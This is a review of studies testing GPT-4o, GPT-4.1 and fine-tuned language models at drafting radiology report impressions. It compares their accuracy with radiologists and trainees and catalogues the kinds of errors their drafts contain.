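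For another patient in the study, the radiologist wrote a single line reporting a negative chest with no acute embolus. Even with ten matched examples, GPT-4o listed nine items, including a small hernia, an 11 mm liver lesion that it called a cyst or benign growth, and a 12 mm thyroid nodule for which it recommended an ultrasound. Most of this is clutter to an emergency doctor. The thyroid nodule is harder to dismiss, because whether it needs an ultrasound depends on the patient's age and risk factors, and some radiologists would have mentioned it.

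### GPT-4o against trainees

*Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* (Khatami, Abbaspour-Raddakheli and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with trainee doctors at the Ottawa Hospital in Canada. The trainees wrote the findings for 200 PET-CT reports between September and December 2024. They also wrote half of the impressions, and GPT-4o wrote the other half. Three nuclear medicine physicians rated the impressions without knowing which ones GPT-4o had written.

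Two of the trainees were radiology residents with little experience of nuclear medicine. The other four were fellows from abroad, who had already worked with PET-CT or completed at least a year of specialist training.

| Measure | GPT-4o (100) | All trainees (100) | Residents (26) | Fellows (74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated correct | 92% | 91% | 84.6% | 93.2% |
| Completeness (out of 5) | 4.52 | 4.09 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
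| Clarity (out of 5) | 4.49 | 4.35 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Organisation (out of 5) | 4.22 | 4.39 | 4.31 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.31 | 4.14 | 3.85 | 4.24 |
| Next step given, where raters expected one | 83% | 59% | 53% | 61% |
| Possible negative effect on the patient | 3% | 4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

The difference in completeness was statistically significant (P = 0.001), but the difference in correctness was not. With 100 impressions in each group, the true gap in correctness could be from about 7 points in the trainees' favour to 9 points in GPT-4o's. Khatami and colleagues call GPT-4o's correctness "noninferior", but they too set no margin in advance.

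The prompt in this study was far better than the one in Sun and colleagues' test. The researchers refined it on trial cases, limited the impression to three sections, and asked for a diagnosis or differential diagnosis and suitable next steps. They also gave GPT-4o a list of certainty terms matched to probabilities, from under 10% to over 90%. At least one certainty term appeared in 94% of GPT-4o's impressions and 81% of the trainees'. GPT-4o's high figures for certainty terms and next steps are partly due to these instructions, and trainees given the same instructions might have narrowed the gap.

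The trainees could also consult clinical notes, pathology results and earlier scans, while GPT-4o received only the written report. This extra information did not necessarily raise the trainees' scores, because the raters worked from the written report too. A trainee who correctly used a biopsy result from the notes might have lost marks for a statement that the raters could not verify.

Other features of the design weaken the comparison. GPT-4o and the trainees wrote about different patients, so one group may have had easier cases. Only one physician rated most of the impressions, and all three raters co-wrote the paper. They agreed well (0.71, where 1 is perfect) on the impressions they rated in common, but these came from only 12 cases.

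Khatami and colleagues give different figures in the abstract and body of their paper. In the abstract, raters criticised excessive length in 33% of cases for GPT-4o and 0% for trainees. In the body, they did so for 3 of 100 GPT-4o impressions and none of the trainees'. The abstract also gives 74% for criticism of the trainees' accuracy and 19% for GPT-4o's, but the body gives three impressions for each. The lower counts are probably right, because they appear in both the text and the tables. They do not establish a difference in length. Fisher's exact test, the paper's stated method, gives P ≈ 0.25 for 3 of 100 against 0 of 100, not the reported 0.04.

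These results matter most to teaching hospitals, where senior doctors already correct trainees' drafts. A model that makes about as many errors as a trainee and omits less could fit into that routine. The study did not compare GPT-4o with experienced radiologists, so it doesn't show whether one working alone would do better to start from the model's draft than from their own.

### GPT-4o against qualified radiologists

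In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026) compared 21 GPT-4o reports on MRI of the lower spine with 104 written by five board-certified radiologists in Milan. One radiologist and two residents rated the reports without being told which ones GPT-4o had written. On a five-point scale for the conclusions, the radiologist's median rating was 4 for the human reports and 2 for GPT-4o's. One resident's medians were 5 and 2, and the other's were 5 and 4.

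The gap is large, but the study is a poor test of drafting because GPT-4o wrote entire reports and based them on scenarios the researchers had invented, while the radiologists' reports described real patients. If the scenarios lacked detail, GPT-4o's reports would too, regardless of the model's ability. The radiologist who rated the reports had also helped construct the scenarios, so the blinding may have failed for that rater. Before the rating, three people checked GPT-4o's reports for implausible statements and found none, which suggests that the low marks reflect missing detail or weak structure more than false conclusions.

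The same raters, along with a general practitioner and an orthopaedic surgeon, guessed who had written each report. Their accuracy ranged from 65.6% to 94.4%. Because people wrote 83% of the reports, a rater who answered "human" every time would have been more accurate than three of the five. The surgeon correctly identified 19 of GPT-4o's 21 reports but also mistook 25 of the 104 human reports for AI.

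AuntMinnie's *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?* describes a larger study, also unfavourable to GPT-4o, in which evaluators judged 43.1% of its impressions completely consistent with radiologists' original reports.

### Getting the diagnosis right

Ratings of a whole impression reflect its length, order and style as well as its diagnosis. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether models named the right disease, using 4,293 reports from three Chinese hospitals. (This is a different team from the one that counted reporting errors in Kunming.) Neuroradiologists had used each patient's full medical record to assign one or more of 15 brain conditions, or "normal". A model's answer counted as correct only if its list of diagnoses matched theirs exactly.

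DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, did best of ten openly available models. It matched the whole list for 72.0% of patients when given the findings as the radiologist wrote them, and for 87.1% when another model first rearranged the findings into a fixed template and the prompt included the patient's clinical information. The models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) matched the whole list for only about 30% of patients, even with the template and clinical information.

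The clinical information helps because some diagnoses are more likely given the patient's history, such as a bruise on the brain after a head injury or a brain metastasis in someone with a known cancer elsewhere. The template may have made the task artificially easy, because the model that rearranged the findings also condensed them into summaries aligned with the possible diagnoses. A hospital that pastes ordinary findings into a chat window should not expect the higher figure.

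DeepSeek-R1's accuracy reached 97.6% when it could offer three candidates for each diagnosis, and the correct one was usually first. This is a more generous test, but radiologists often write a short differential diagnosis in difficult cases.

Radiologists also find this task hard. Six radiologists with 2 to 12 years' experience read the findings of 500 brain MRI reports and, without AI help, named the complete set of diagnoses for 74.6% of patients. DeepSeek-R1's 87.1% comes from a different set of reports, so the two figures do not show that the model beat the radiologists. The radiologists also worked without the images, which they would normally have.

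Wang and colleagues excluded patients whose diagnosis remained uncertain, patients who had undergone brain surgery, and scans done for comparison with an earlier one. These cases are common in hospitals, and the wording of an impression matters most in them because the radiologist has to convey doubt or change over time.

### Newer models

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, appears to be the newest general-purpose model in a published blinded comparison with radiologists' impressions. In that study, by Phadke and colleagues, radiologists preferred the model's drafts less often than the human impressions, while cancer doctors had no significant preference.

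Reader studies are slow. The Ottawa reports date from late 2024, and the results came out in July 2026. In their 2026 review, Matsuo and colleagues still discuss tests of the original GPT-4 by Sun and colleagues and by Ziegelmayer and colleagues. They also stress that a fair comparison must specify the prompt, including any examples and output limits. This applies to comparisons over time too, because if a 2026 model with a carefully refined prompt outscored GPT-4 with a one-line limit, the result would not show how much of the gain came from the model.

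The closest evidence on more recent models concerns the easier task of rewording finished impressions for patients. These impressions already contain the diagnosis, so the models do not have to infer one from the findings. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested six models on this task. The researchers altered terms in the impressions or deleted whole items, then checked whether the patient's version changed to match. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, stayed faithful to the source and rarely added anything. The raters, including the radiologists, agreed least about which statements were invented.

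## Does training a model on radiology reports close the gap?

Training a model on radiologists' own impressions closes much of the gap, though more in style and choice of content than in accuracy. In two large Chinese studies, fine-tuned models did better than GPT-4o. In smaller studies, specialists still rated fine-tuned drafts as less accurate than radiologists' impressions. The drafts also resembled radiologists' impressions less closely at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Most of these models were small or old when researchers tested them, so the results don't show what the same training would do for a model from 2026.

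### How fine-tuning works

Researchers take a past report, give the model everything except the impression, and have it predict the radiologist's impression one token at a time. At each position, the training software looks up the probability that the model gave to the token the radiologist actually wrote, and adds its negative logarithm to a running total, called the loss:

L = −log P(*y*₁ | *x*) − log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − log P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) − …

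Here *x* is the rest of the report, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the radiologist's tokens in order. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave 5% adds about 3. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. Serapio and colleagues made one adjustment for every 128 reports, or about 2,200 per pass through their training data.

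A model trained on a department's reports picks up that department's habits. If the radiologists nearly always write "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" after normal findings, that phrase becomes the most likely continuation. If the findings in thousands of chest CT reports mention calcium in the aorta but the impressions rarely mention it, the model learns to leave it out. Each training impression also ends with an end-of-text marker, so a model trained on three-item impressions learns to give that marker a high probability after the third item.

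An individual radiologist's habits are harder to learn, because two radiologists can write different impressions from the same findings. Matsuo and colleagues say this dependence on personal style is one reason impressions are difficult to automate. The model's input needs to indicate whose impression to predict, for example with a code for the radiologist.

An error of meaning may add only as much to the training loss as a change of wording. If the radiologist wrote "right" and the model gave "right" and "left" a probability of 50% each, that adds 0.69 to the loss. If the radiologist wrote "suspicious" and the model split the probability equally between "suspicious" and "concerning", that also adds 0.69, although the two words mean nearly the same thing. Naming the wrong side could send a surgeon to the healthy lung. Over many thousands of reports, the model does learn to copy the side from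 the findings because that lowers the loss, but the training puts no extra weight on getting sides right.

During training, the model always continues from the radiologist's words, a method called teacher forcing. When it drafts an impression for a new patient, it continues from its own words, so a mistake in the first item can affect the rest.

### Chest CT reports in San Francisco

The T5 model that Serapio and colleagues fine-tuned wrote impressions nearly as good as those of the hospital's own chest radiologists. The table shows how the study's five readers, also chest radiologists, rated the model's drafts and the radiologists' originals for clinical accuracy (out of 4), and how many words they changed.

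| Type of case | Accuracy: drafts | Accuracy: radiologists | Words edited: drafts | Words edited: radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.56 | 3.75 | 12.3 | 5.7 |
| Acute or emergency findings | 3.64 | 3.71 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Cancer staging | 3.59 | 3.67 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| Other | 3.40 | 3.86 | 18.1 | 2.5 |

Across all cases, the differences in accuracy (P = .009) and in words edited (P = .003) were statistically significant. The differences in style (3.37 for the drafts, 3.54 for the radiologists), grammar (3.92 and 3.87) and editing time (18.3 and 12.2 seconds) were not. The model's grammar was at least as good as the radiologists', so its main weakness was content.

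The 40 drafts and 20 originals came from different patients, so some of the gap could reflect harder cases on one side. The P values also probably overstate the strength of the evidence. The published confidence interval for the drafts' accuracy, 3.46 to 3.67, is about as narrow as 200 independent ratings would give, but five readers rated each of only 40 drafts, and ratings of the same draft tend to be similar.

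Results for the "other" group need the most caution. The group has only nine drafts and seven originals, covering interstitial lung disease (inflammation or scarring of the lung's supporting tissue), nodules, lung transplants and an aneurysm. The transplant and aneurysm cases were all among the originals.

The wider gap has a plausible medical explanation, however. An emergency scan usually answers a specific question, such as whether there is a clot, and the findings often state the answer outright. In interstitial lung disease, the radiologist has to recognise a pattern across several findings and name it, and experts disagree about the names. The lowest-scoring draft in the study gave a name that readers disputed.

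Training also did not make the model consistently brief. Readers changed an average of 15.1 words in the draft when the radiologist's own impression was short (at most 27 words), compared with 7.7 when it was long. The model tended to repeat details that radiologists usually leave out, such as the size of a lymph node or the number of the image that showed a finding.

### PET reports in a named physician's style

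Tie, Shin and colleagues, in *Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned twelve open models on 37,370 PET reports from 65 physicians at one institution. Their preprint, *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, explains that they taught the models each physician's style by putting a token that identified the physician before the findings in the input. PEGASUS, a model designed for summarising text, scored best on the automatic metrics that agreed most closely with a physician's ratings.

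Three nuclear medicine physicians then reviewed PEGASUS's drafts for 24 reports each, 12 of their own and 12 by colleagues. For their own reports, they gave the drafts a mean utility of 4.08 out of 5 and their original impressions 4.75. The drafts scored furthest below the originals on factual correctness (2.58 out of 3, against 2.97) and recommendations (2.69 against 3.00). The gap was smaller for interpretation and jargon (2.78 against 2.94).

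The physicians rated colleagues' impressions about as low overall as the drafts, so some of the difference is probably a preference for their own work. But personal taste is a better explanation for low marks on organisation, a main fault of the colleagues' impressions, than for low marks on factual correctness. The model seems to have learned the physicians' style more fully than their judgment.

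Changing the physician's token can also change the medical advice. In one published example, a patient with lung cancer had a nodule in the left adrenal gland. Physician 1, who read the scan, noted that the nodule had been stable and called it most consistent with a benign fatty growth. In Physician 1's style, PEGASUS called the nodule indeterminate and recommended a dedicated CT or MRI. In Physician 2's style, it again called the nodule indeterminate but wrote that it could be monitored on future surveillance scans.

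The researchers present the two drafts as similar diagnoses in different styles, but under one the patient gets an extra scan soon, and under the other the patient waits for the next routine scan. Both may be reasonable, since radiologists differ in how readily they recommend further tests. But a hospital that buys drafts "in your own style" also gets each radiologist's threshold for recommending a scan, even if it is too low or too high.

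### What counts as acceptable

Some of the most favourable results for fine-tuned models depend on a loose standard. RSNA Daily Bulletin's *Saving Time, Building Confidence and Expanding Patient Access* (2022) describes a test of an impression-drafting model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Parisa Kaviani, a research fellow there, presents the results. Nuance, the Microsoft company that makes Smart Impression, had trained the model on 9.8 million reports, and the team ran it on 12,000 reports by five chest radiologists. The article is promotional. It quotes a Nuance executive and ends by inviting readers to the company's conference booth.

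Two other chest radiologists compared the drafts with the originals. They rated the match in style as perfect for 87.8% of drafts, acceptable for 11.7% and unacceptable for 0.5%. Yet 4% of the drafts needed major changes, so at least 3.5% were rated perfect or acceptable for style but had a serious fault elsewhere.

Most of the drafts that needed major changes were for reports that require the writer to do more than condense the findings, either because the impression has several items or because the findings do not state the possible diagnoses or the change over time.

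The drafts always matched the findings on side and location, while 2% of the radiologists' impressions did not. A model can match the findings by copying them reliably, which is useful as long as they give the correct side.

Phadke and colleagues cite another evaluation, a 2024 preprint by Kaviani and colleagues, in criticising studies that count an impression as "acceptable" if it needs major changes but is still helpful. Under that definition, a draft could name the wrong diagnosis, need rewriting, and still count as a success because it saved some typing. Several of these critics work for Rad AI, which competes with Microsoft, but their objection is sound, because a radiologist who is about to sign wants to know how many drafts are correct without changes.

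AuntMinnie's *Radiology-specific LLM generates professional report impressions* describes another favourable study, published in *Radiology* in September 2024. Lu Zhang's team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started with WiNGPT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it further on 20 gigabytes of medical and general text, then fine-tuned it on a smaller set that included 800 radiology reports. An expert panel compared its drafts with radiologists' final impressions for 1,014 patients, covering CT, MRI, X-rays and mammograms, and gave the drafts a median score of 5 out of 5.

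That score was for the language of the drafts, and with a median of 5, almost half of them could still have scored lower. In a larger set of 3,988 patients, the researchers measured how much of the radiologist's impression the draft contained (median recall 0.775) and how much of the draft appeared in the radiologist's impression (precision 0.84). Neither measure separates a false statement from a true one that the radiologist left out. All the reports came from one centre, so the study doesn't show how the model would do elsewhere.

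### Two large comparisons with GPT-4o

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning improves content comes from *Comparison of a Specialized Large Language Model with GPT-4o*, published in August 2025. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 2 on 956,219 CT and MRI reports from a cancer hospital to create LLM-RadSum. Three senior radiologists and two clinicians then rated drafts by LLM-RadSum and GPT-4o for 1,800 reports from that hospital and four others.

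More detailed results in AuntMinnie's account of the study and in *Specialised AI Model Surpasses GPT-4o in Radiology Report Summarisation*, an article in the trade publication HealthManagement, show a far larger gap between LLM-RadSum and GPT-4o than the modest one the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, more than 81.5% of LLM-RadSum's drafts met the raters' standards, while at least 27.8% of GPT-4o's needed adjustments, which leaves at most 72.2% that didn't.

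| Measure | LLM-RadSum | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Completely consistent with the original report | 88.9% | 43.1% |
| Logically structured and concise | 97.8% | Not given |
| Safe to sign without edits | 81.5% | At most 25.3% |
| Answers the clinical question | 91.3% | 72.2% |

The two figures in the abstract come from different rows. The 81.5% is LLM-RadSum's lowest result on any measure, and the 27.8% matches GPT-4o's result for answering the clinical question, which is apparently GPT-4o's best.

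At most 81.5% of LLM-RadSum's drafts passed all four tests, and the share would be only 59.5% if no draft failed more than one test. The 81.5% figure doesn't itself measure how many passed all four, because a draft can be safe to sign and still not answer the question.

Most of GPT-4o's faults were minor. In 74.7% of its drafts, the raters found errors that a radiologist could correct with minimal edits. HealthManagement says the model tended to add redundant material and to "over-diagnose negative findings", that is, to report disease where the findings describe none. Unlike the redundancy, which is a matter of style, overdiagnosis is an error of meaning and could lead to needless tests.

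Two features of the test call for caution. The researchers excluded follow-up reports, many of which lacked a full impression, so the test probably included few difficult comparisons over time. Also, "consistent with the original report" can mean consistent with the findings or with the radiologist's impression. If raters compared the drafts with the impression, a model trained to imitate that hospital's impressions had an advantage beyond getting the facts right.

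Merel Huisman of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands co-wrote an editorial that *Radiology* published with the study. AuntMinnie reports that she regarded LLM-RadSum as a research result, not as a step towards a medical device that many hospitals could use.

Li, Wang and Miao (2026) fine-tuned a model called MIRA (Medical Imaging Report Assistant) on CT, MRI and X-ray reports. The reports came from a collection of 1.87 million, written at 42 hospitals in 22 Chinese provinces between January 2019 and August 2024. MIRA scored higher than GPT-4o for similarity to radiologists' impressions. Twenty-four radiologists from six centres also compared MIRA's drafts with the reference impressions without knowing which was which.

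In that comparison, MIRA matched or exceeded the reference in 69% of cases, according to *MIRA*, a summary from the medical training company OC Academy. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines wins and ties. MIRA lost in the other 31%, so it was clearly ahead if ties were rare, but it lost more often than it won if ties made up more than 38% of cases.

A combined count of wins and ties reveals little about a model's quality. In 2018, a small neural network built by Yuhao Zhang and colleagues at Stanford did at least as well as radiologists in 67% of cases, according to AuntMinnie's *AI automatically generates radiology impressions*. The 2026 percentage is almost the same, even though language models improved enormously in between. The reports and raters were different, so the similar percentages don't mean that drafting hadn't improved.

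### Examples in the prompt instead of training

The model that doctors rated in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* was GPT-4, which the researchers had not fine-tuned. Instead, for each new report, they put the past reports with the most similar text in its prompt as examples, adding as many as would fit. Other researchers often cite the paper as evidence for fine-tuning. For example, Phadke and colleagues write that it agrees with their finding that fine-tuning closes the gap.

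On the radiology task, the five radiologists found GPT-4's impressions more complete than the originals. Length doesn't explain this, because GPT-4's impressions averaged 47 tokens and the radiologists' 44. The researchers also describe GPT-4 as more correct on radiology reports. Its impressions were not rated more concise, although its summaries were on the study's other two tasks. The researchers suggest that the instruction was too vague, since it asked for an impression "with minimal text" but set no word limit.

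The same team fine-tuned several open models with a method that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. On chest X-ray reports, fine-tuning the better open models usually gave higher automatic scores than giving them a single example in the prompt. With enough examples in the prompt, however, most models scored higher than the best fine-tuned one, FLAN-T5, which has 2.7 billion parameters. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 with this method because its weights are not public, so the comparison is between a large model given examples and small models that were fine-tuned.

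These tests date from 2023, but they raise a question about later comparisons that gave a general-purpose model no examples. Without examples, the model has no information about how long the hospital's impressions are or what its radiologists leave out. If it does worse than a fine-tuned model, the reason may be this missing information, which a few well-chosen examples could supply. Phadke and colleagues acknowledge that they gave GPT-4.1 no examples when they compared it with Rad AI's model.

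Examples are also easier for a hospital to change than a fine-tuned model. If the department adopts new guidelines on lung nodules, someone can replace the examples that afternoon. A fine-tuned model will keep reproducing the old advice until someone retrains it on new reports.

### Moving to another hospital

A model trained on one department's reports produces drafts that look less like another department's impressions. The table shows how much wording the drafts share with radiologists' impressions, both at the hospital that supplied the training reports and elsewhere. The scores use different scales, so only the changes between the two settings are comparable.

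| Model and reports | Training hospital | Elsewhere | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio and colleagues' T5, CT | 46.5 | 40.7 | −12% |
| Serapio and colleagues' T5, MRI | 44.2 | 37.9 | −14% |
| Serapio and colleagues' T5, ultrasound | 51.0 | 24.6 | −52% |
| LLM-RadSum, CT and MRI | 0.75 | 0.44 | −41% |

PEGASUS's score fell by 29% when Tie and colleagues tested it on 100 reports from a Hodgkin lymphoma trial run by a children's cancer group.

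The San Francisco results are surprising because the two hospitals are so similar. They belong to the same institution, and both use structured reports that residents draft and a senior radiologist revises. But the second hospital is a county trauma centre, where about 35% of the reports came from the emergency department, compared with 12% in the training data. That difference may have contributed, though the researchers do not explain why results worsened so much more for ultrasound than for CT.

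A lower score does not necessarily mean a worse draft. If radiologists at one hospital write "no sonographic evidence of gallstones" and those at another write "normal gallbladder", a correct draft can share almost no words with the reference. PEGASUS was bound to lose points for such differences, because the researchers had it imitate three of their own physicians, while 62 outsiders had written the references. Tie and colleagues say that physicians might have rated the drafts more favorably than the scores suggest.

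The drop could also hide real errors. A model trained at a cancer hospital may have learned that an enlarged lymph node usually means cancer has spread, but at a general hospital infection is often the better explanation. To test for this, clinicians would have to rate drafts from the new hospital separately. Zheng and colleagues' 1,800 rated reports included some from outside hospitals, but the abstract does not give separate ratings for them.

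Few researchers test their models outside their own hospital. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review in which only two of 30 studies used data from institutions or populations not involved in developing the model.

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by including information about the hospital and the type of scan in MIRA's prompt, which brought its drafts closer to the reference impressions. The hospital information is similar to the physician token in the PET study, but for a whole site. It should work best for hospitals already in the training data, because the model has not learned the reporting habits of a new one.

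### Truth or style?

The evidence that training improves style is stronger than the evidence that it improves correctness. When Phadke and colleagues had radiologists rate impressions of their own past cases, Rad AI's fine-tuned drafts and GPT-4.1's scored almost the same for correctness (2.88 and 2.87 out of 3), but Rad AI's scored much higher for conciseness (2.84 versus 1.30). Similarly, when the Peking University team added examples to prompts, conciseness improved a lot and correctness only a little.

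Training on medical text in general did not help either. Tie and colleagues fine-tuned two biomedical models and the plain versions of both on their PET reports. BioBART scored 38.9 for shared wording and plain BART 38.6, while Clinical-T5 scored 39.4 and plain T5 40.3. In the study with GPT-4, a version of the open model Alpaca with extra training on medical questions and answers did worse than the original at summarising clinical text. These models seem to have lacked practice at writing impressions, not medical vocabulary. But most of this evidence comes from automatic scores, which would miss much of any improvement in medical reasoning.

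LLM-RadSum is the main evidence on the other side. Its lead over GPT-4o in consistency, 88.9% to 43.1%, is too large to dismiss as a matter of taste, even if the measure favoured it. This may be partly because style and truth overlap in an impression. A radiologist who leaves out a cyst for brevity is also judging it harmless. A model that learns to omit such cysts makes fewer statements that could be wrong, and it avoids suggesting that they matter. But it may also omit the occasional cyst that does matter, because the difference may depend on a detail that was rare in its training data.

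*Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models* includes a test that depends much less on wording. Doctors use the Deauville score, from 1 to 5, to describe how active a lymphoma looks on a PET scan compared with normal tissue. After treatment, a low score usually means a good response, and a 4 or 5 suggests that active disease remains. The researchers took 405 lymphoma reports in which the physician had given a score in the impression, and checked whether the models' drafts led to the same score.

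PEGASUS's drafts gave lymphoma patients the same score as the physician in 76.7% of cases. Most of the errors were probably only one point off, judging by the weighted agreement of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and near misses count for more than distant ones. That is good for a small model, and a human expert in an earlier study managed 66% with redacted reports and images, though on different patients. Still, a one-point error between 3 and 4 can change whether a doctor thinks the treatment has worked.

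Fine-tuned models can also get plain facts wrong. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain after a stroke. It found hallucinations, meaning statements that were false or had no basis in the report, at rates of 23–25% in four models. About 45% of these errors concerned which side the affected vessel was on. Summarising a procedure is a different task from writing an impression, so these rates do not apply to impressions. But the reports usually gave the side, and the fine-tuned models still did not copy it reliably.

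## What errors of meaning appear in the drafts, and what causes them?

Clinicians have found similar errors of meaning in drafts from very different models. Some drafts leave out an important finding or add something that the findings don't support. Others describe an abnormality as unchanged when the findings include no comparison, or state a diagnosis too confidently. Many of these errors probably happen because the model lacks information the radiologist had, such as earlier scans and the patient's history. But few experiments have isolated a single cause, and the studies give examples of several types of error without counts.

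An error of meaning gives the referring doctor a false or incomplete understanding of the patient's condition. Replacing "suspicious for lung cancer" with "concerning for lung cancer", for instance, changes only the wording, because both phrases would lead to the same referral.

The table shows how each type of error might look for the invented patient. His CT showed a spiculated right upper lobe nodule that had grown from 6 to 9 mm, a stable 4 mm nodule on the left, a small right pleural effusion and no embolism.

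| Type of error | Faulty draft | What the doctor might then do |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "No pulmonary embolism. Small right pleural effusion." | Send the patient home with no follow-up for the nodule |
| Wrong side or site | "Spiculated 9 mm left upper lobe nodule, previously 6 mm." | Name the wrong lung in the referral |
| Wrong size | "Spiculated 4 mm right upper lobe nodule." | Arrange a scan in a year, or none |
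| Wrong change over time | "Spiculated 9 mm right upper lobe nodule, unchanged." | Assume that the nodule is harmless |
| Unsupported statement | "Findings discussed with the emergency doctor by telephone." | Assume, on taking over the next shift, that a colleague has arranged the referral |
| Wrong or too specific diagnosis | "Adenocarcinoma of the right upper lobe." | Tell the patient which type of cancer he has before anyone has examined the tissue |
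| Overcall | "Lung cancer with malignant pleural effusion." | Treat the cancer as too advanced for surgery |
| Undercall | "Right upper lobe nodule, probably a scar." | Leave any follow-up to the patient's family doctor |
| Wrong ranking | The growing nodule comes last, below the stable one | Stop reading after "No pulmonary embolism" |
| Unsuitable advice | "Recommend repeat chest CT in 12 months." | Wait a year, by which time the nodule could measure 13.5 mm |

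These types overlap. "Unchanged" misstates the findings if they record growth, but it is unsupported if they include no comparison. A draft can also show false certainty in either direction, by confidently calling a cancer a scar or a scar a cancer.

### Omissions and additions

The most detailed count of errors is in *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (Trienes, Youssef and colleagues, 2023). Four models, all small predecessors of today's LLMs, drafted impressions for the same 100 chest X-ray reports from the findings alone. Six fifth-year medical students compared the drafts with the radiologists' own impressions. Three students marked each draft, and the researchers settled disagreements by majority vote.

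| Difference from the radiologist's impression | Share of drafts (range across the four models) |
|---|---|
| Omits a finding or interpretation | 43–52% |
| Adds a finding or interpretation | 44–57% |
| Omits a comparison with an earlier scan | 15–19% |
| Adds a comparison with an earlier scan | 6–9% |
| Omits follow-up advice or a note of a conversation | 16–19% |
| Adds follow-up advice or a note of a conversation | 3–8% |
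| Gives the wrong severity | 6–9% |
| Gives the wrong location | 5–8% |
| No error of any kind | 14–22% |

These rates are too old to apply to current models, and they overstate how often the drafts were false. The students compared each draft with the radiologist's impression, so they counted an addition as an error even if the findings supported it. The researchers also used software to check the additions against the findings, and it flagged 23–29% of them as contradictions. The rest may have been true but unnecessary, or may have been neither supported nor contradicted by the findings.

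The figures for severity and location are the least reliable because the students often disagreed about them. Their agreement was 0.41 for severity and 0.25 for location, where 1 is perfect.

Some of the omissions were serious. In one case, the radiologist reported unchanged fluid around the right lung and new spots in the left upper lobe that might be spreading cancer, and a colleague had phoned another doctor about the result. The draft mentioned only the unchanged fluid, so a doctor who relied on it would have thought the patient was stable.

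A larger model produced far fewer unsupported statements. Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLMs for Impression Generation in Radiology Reports through a Multi-Agent System*, checked 100 chest X-ray drafts by Llama 3.1-70B against the findings. Only two were inconsistent, and neither contained an invented abnormality. Part of the difference from the earlier study arises because Zeng and colleagues did not penalise true but unnecessary statements. They also did not count omissions, so their result doesn't show whether a larger model leaves out less.

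Raters in the study by Sun and colleagues complained of missing information, unsupported statements and a "certainty illusion" in GPT-4's drafts, but the paper's text doesn't report how many drafts had each fault.

### Wrong side, size or change over time

In impressions, errors in copying a side or a measurement seem to be less common than omissions. They were more common in the summaries of stroke procedures tested in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*. The models got sides wrong and often misidentified which vessel had been reopened, an error that accounted for 31% of hallucinations. One summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up terms because these reports repeat sides and vessel names so often. A chest CT report that lists six nodules across both lungs might cause the same confusion,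 though none of these studies has tested that.

Errors about change over time are harder to spot. One of the small models that Trienes and colleagues tested described an unchanged hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around a lung) as new. It also added that the patient had a newly placed drain and that someone had paged the referring doctor at 4:45 p.m. The team usually already knows about an unchanged hydropneumothorax, but a new one may need urgent treatment.

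False reassurance is just as dangerous. In *RadAdapt* (2023), three radiologists reviewed drafts by a fine-tuned T5 model on head CT scans. One scan showed a subtle dark area in the left frontal lobe. The radiologist noted in the impression that there were no earlier scans for comparison, but the draft described the area as "consistent with prior studies". Such an area can be a recent stroke, so a doctor who believed it was old might not investigate.

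Reviewers can miss these errors too. In *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology* (Liu, Hyland and colleagues, 2023), a radiologist compared GPT-4's drafts with the original impressions for 120 chest X-ray reports. One draft that the radiologist preferred began "Stable cardiomegaly", meaning an enlarged heart that has not changed. The findings gave the heart's size but no comparison with an earlier image. Liu and colleagues present this draft as more faithful to the findings than the original impression, apparently without noticing that GPT-4 had added "stable".

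### Diagnosis and certainty

In the San Francisco study by Serapio and colleagues, the draft with the lowest average accuracy named what its readers considered the wrong pattern of interstitial lung disease. The model wrote "UIP" (usual interstitial pneumonia) where readers wanted "NSIP" (nonspecific interstitial pneumonia). UIP generally has a worse outlook, and NSIP more often responds to drugs that suppress the immune system, so the wrong label could lead to the wrong treatment. But the researchers acknowledge that choosing between the patterns is subjective.

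Another draft in that study had the opposite fault. It included measurements and image numbers but didn't say whether the findings were nonspecific or concerning for metastasis (cancer that has spread). A cancer doctor can do little with the size of a lymph node without knowing whether the radiologist was worried about it. The draft scored lowest for style, although its most serious fault was one of meaning.

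A different diagnosis may not change the patient's care, as an example from *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models* shows. A patient had a lung nodule that took up little tracer. The original impression suggested a hamartoma, a benign growth, and a CT in three to six months. The draft, by the fine-tuned model PEGASUS, instead suggested inflammation, infection or a low-grade cancer, and advised comparison with earlier or follow-up CTs. The reviewing physician gave the draft full marks. The patient would probably have had another CT under either impression.

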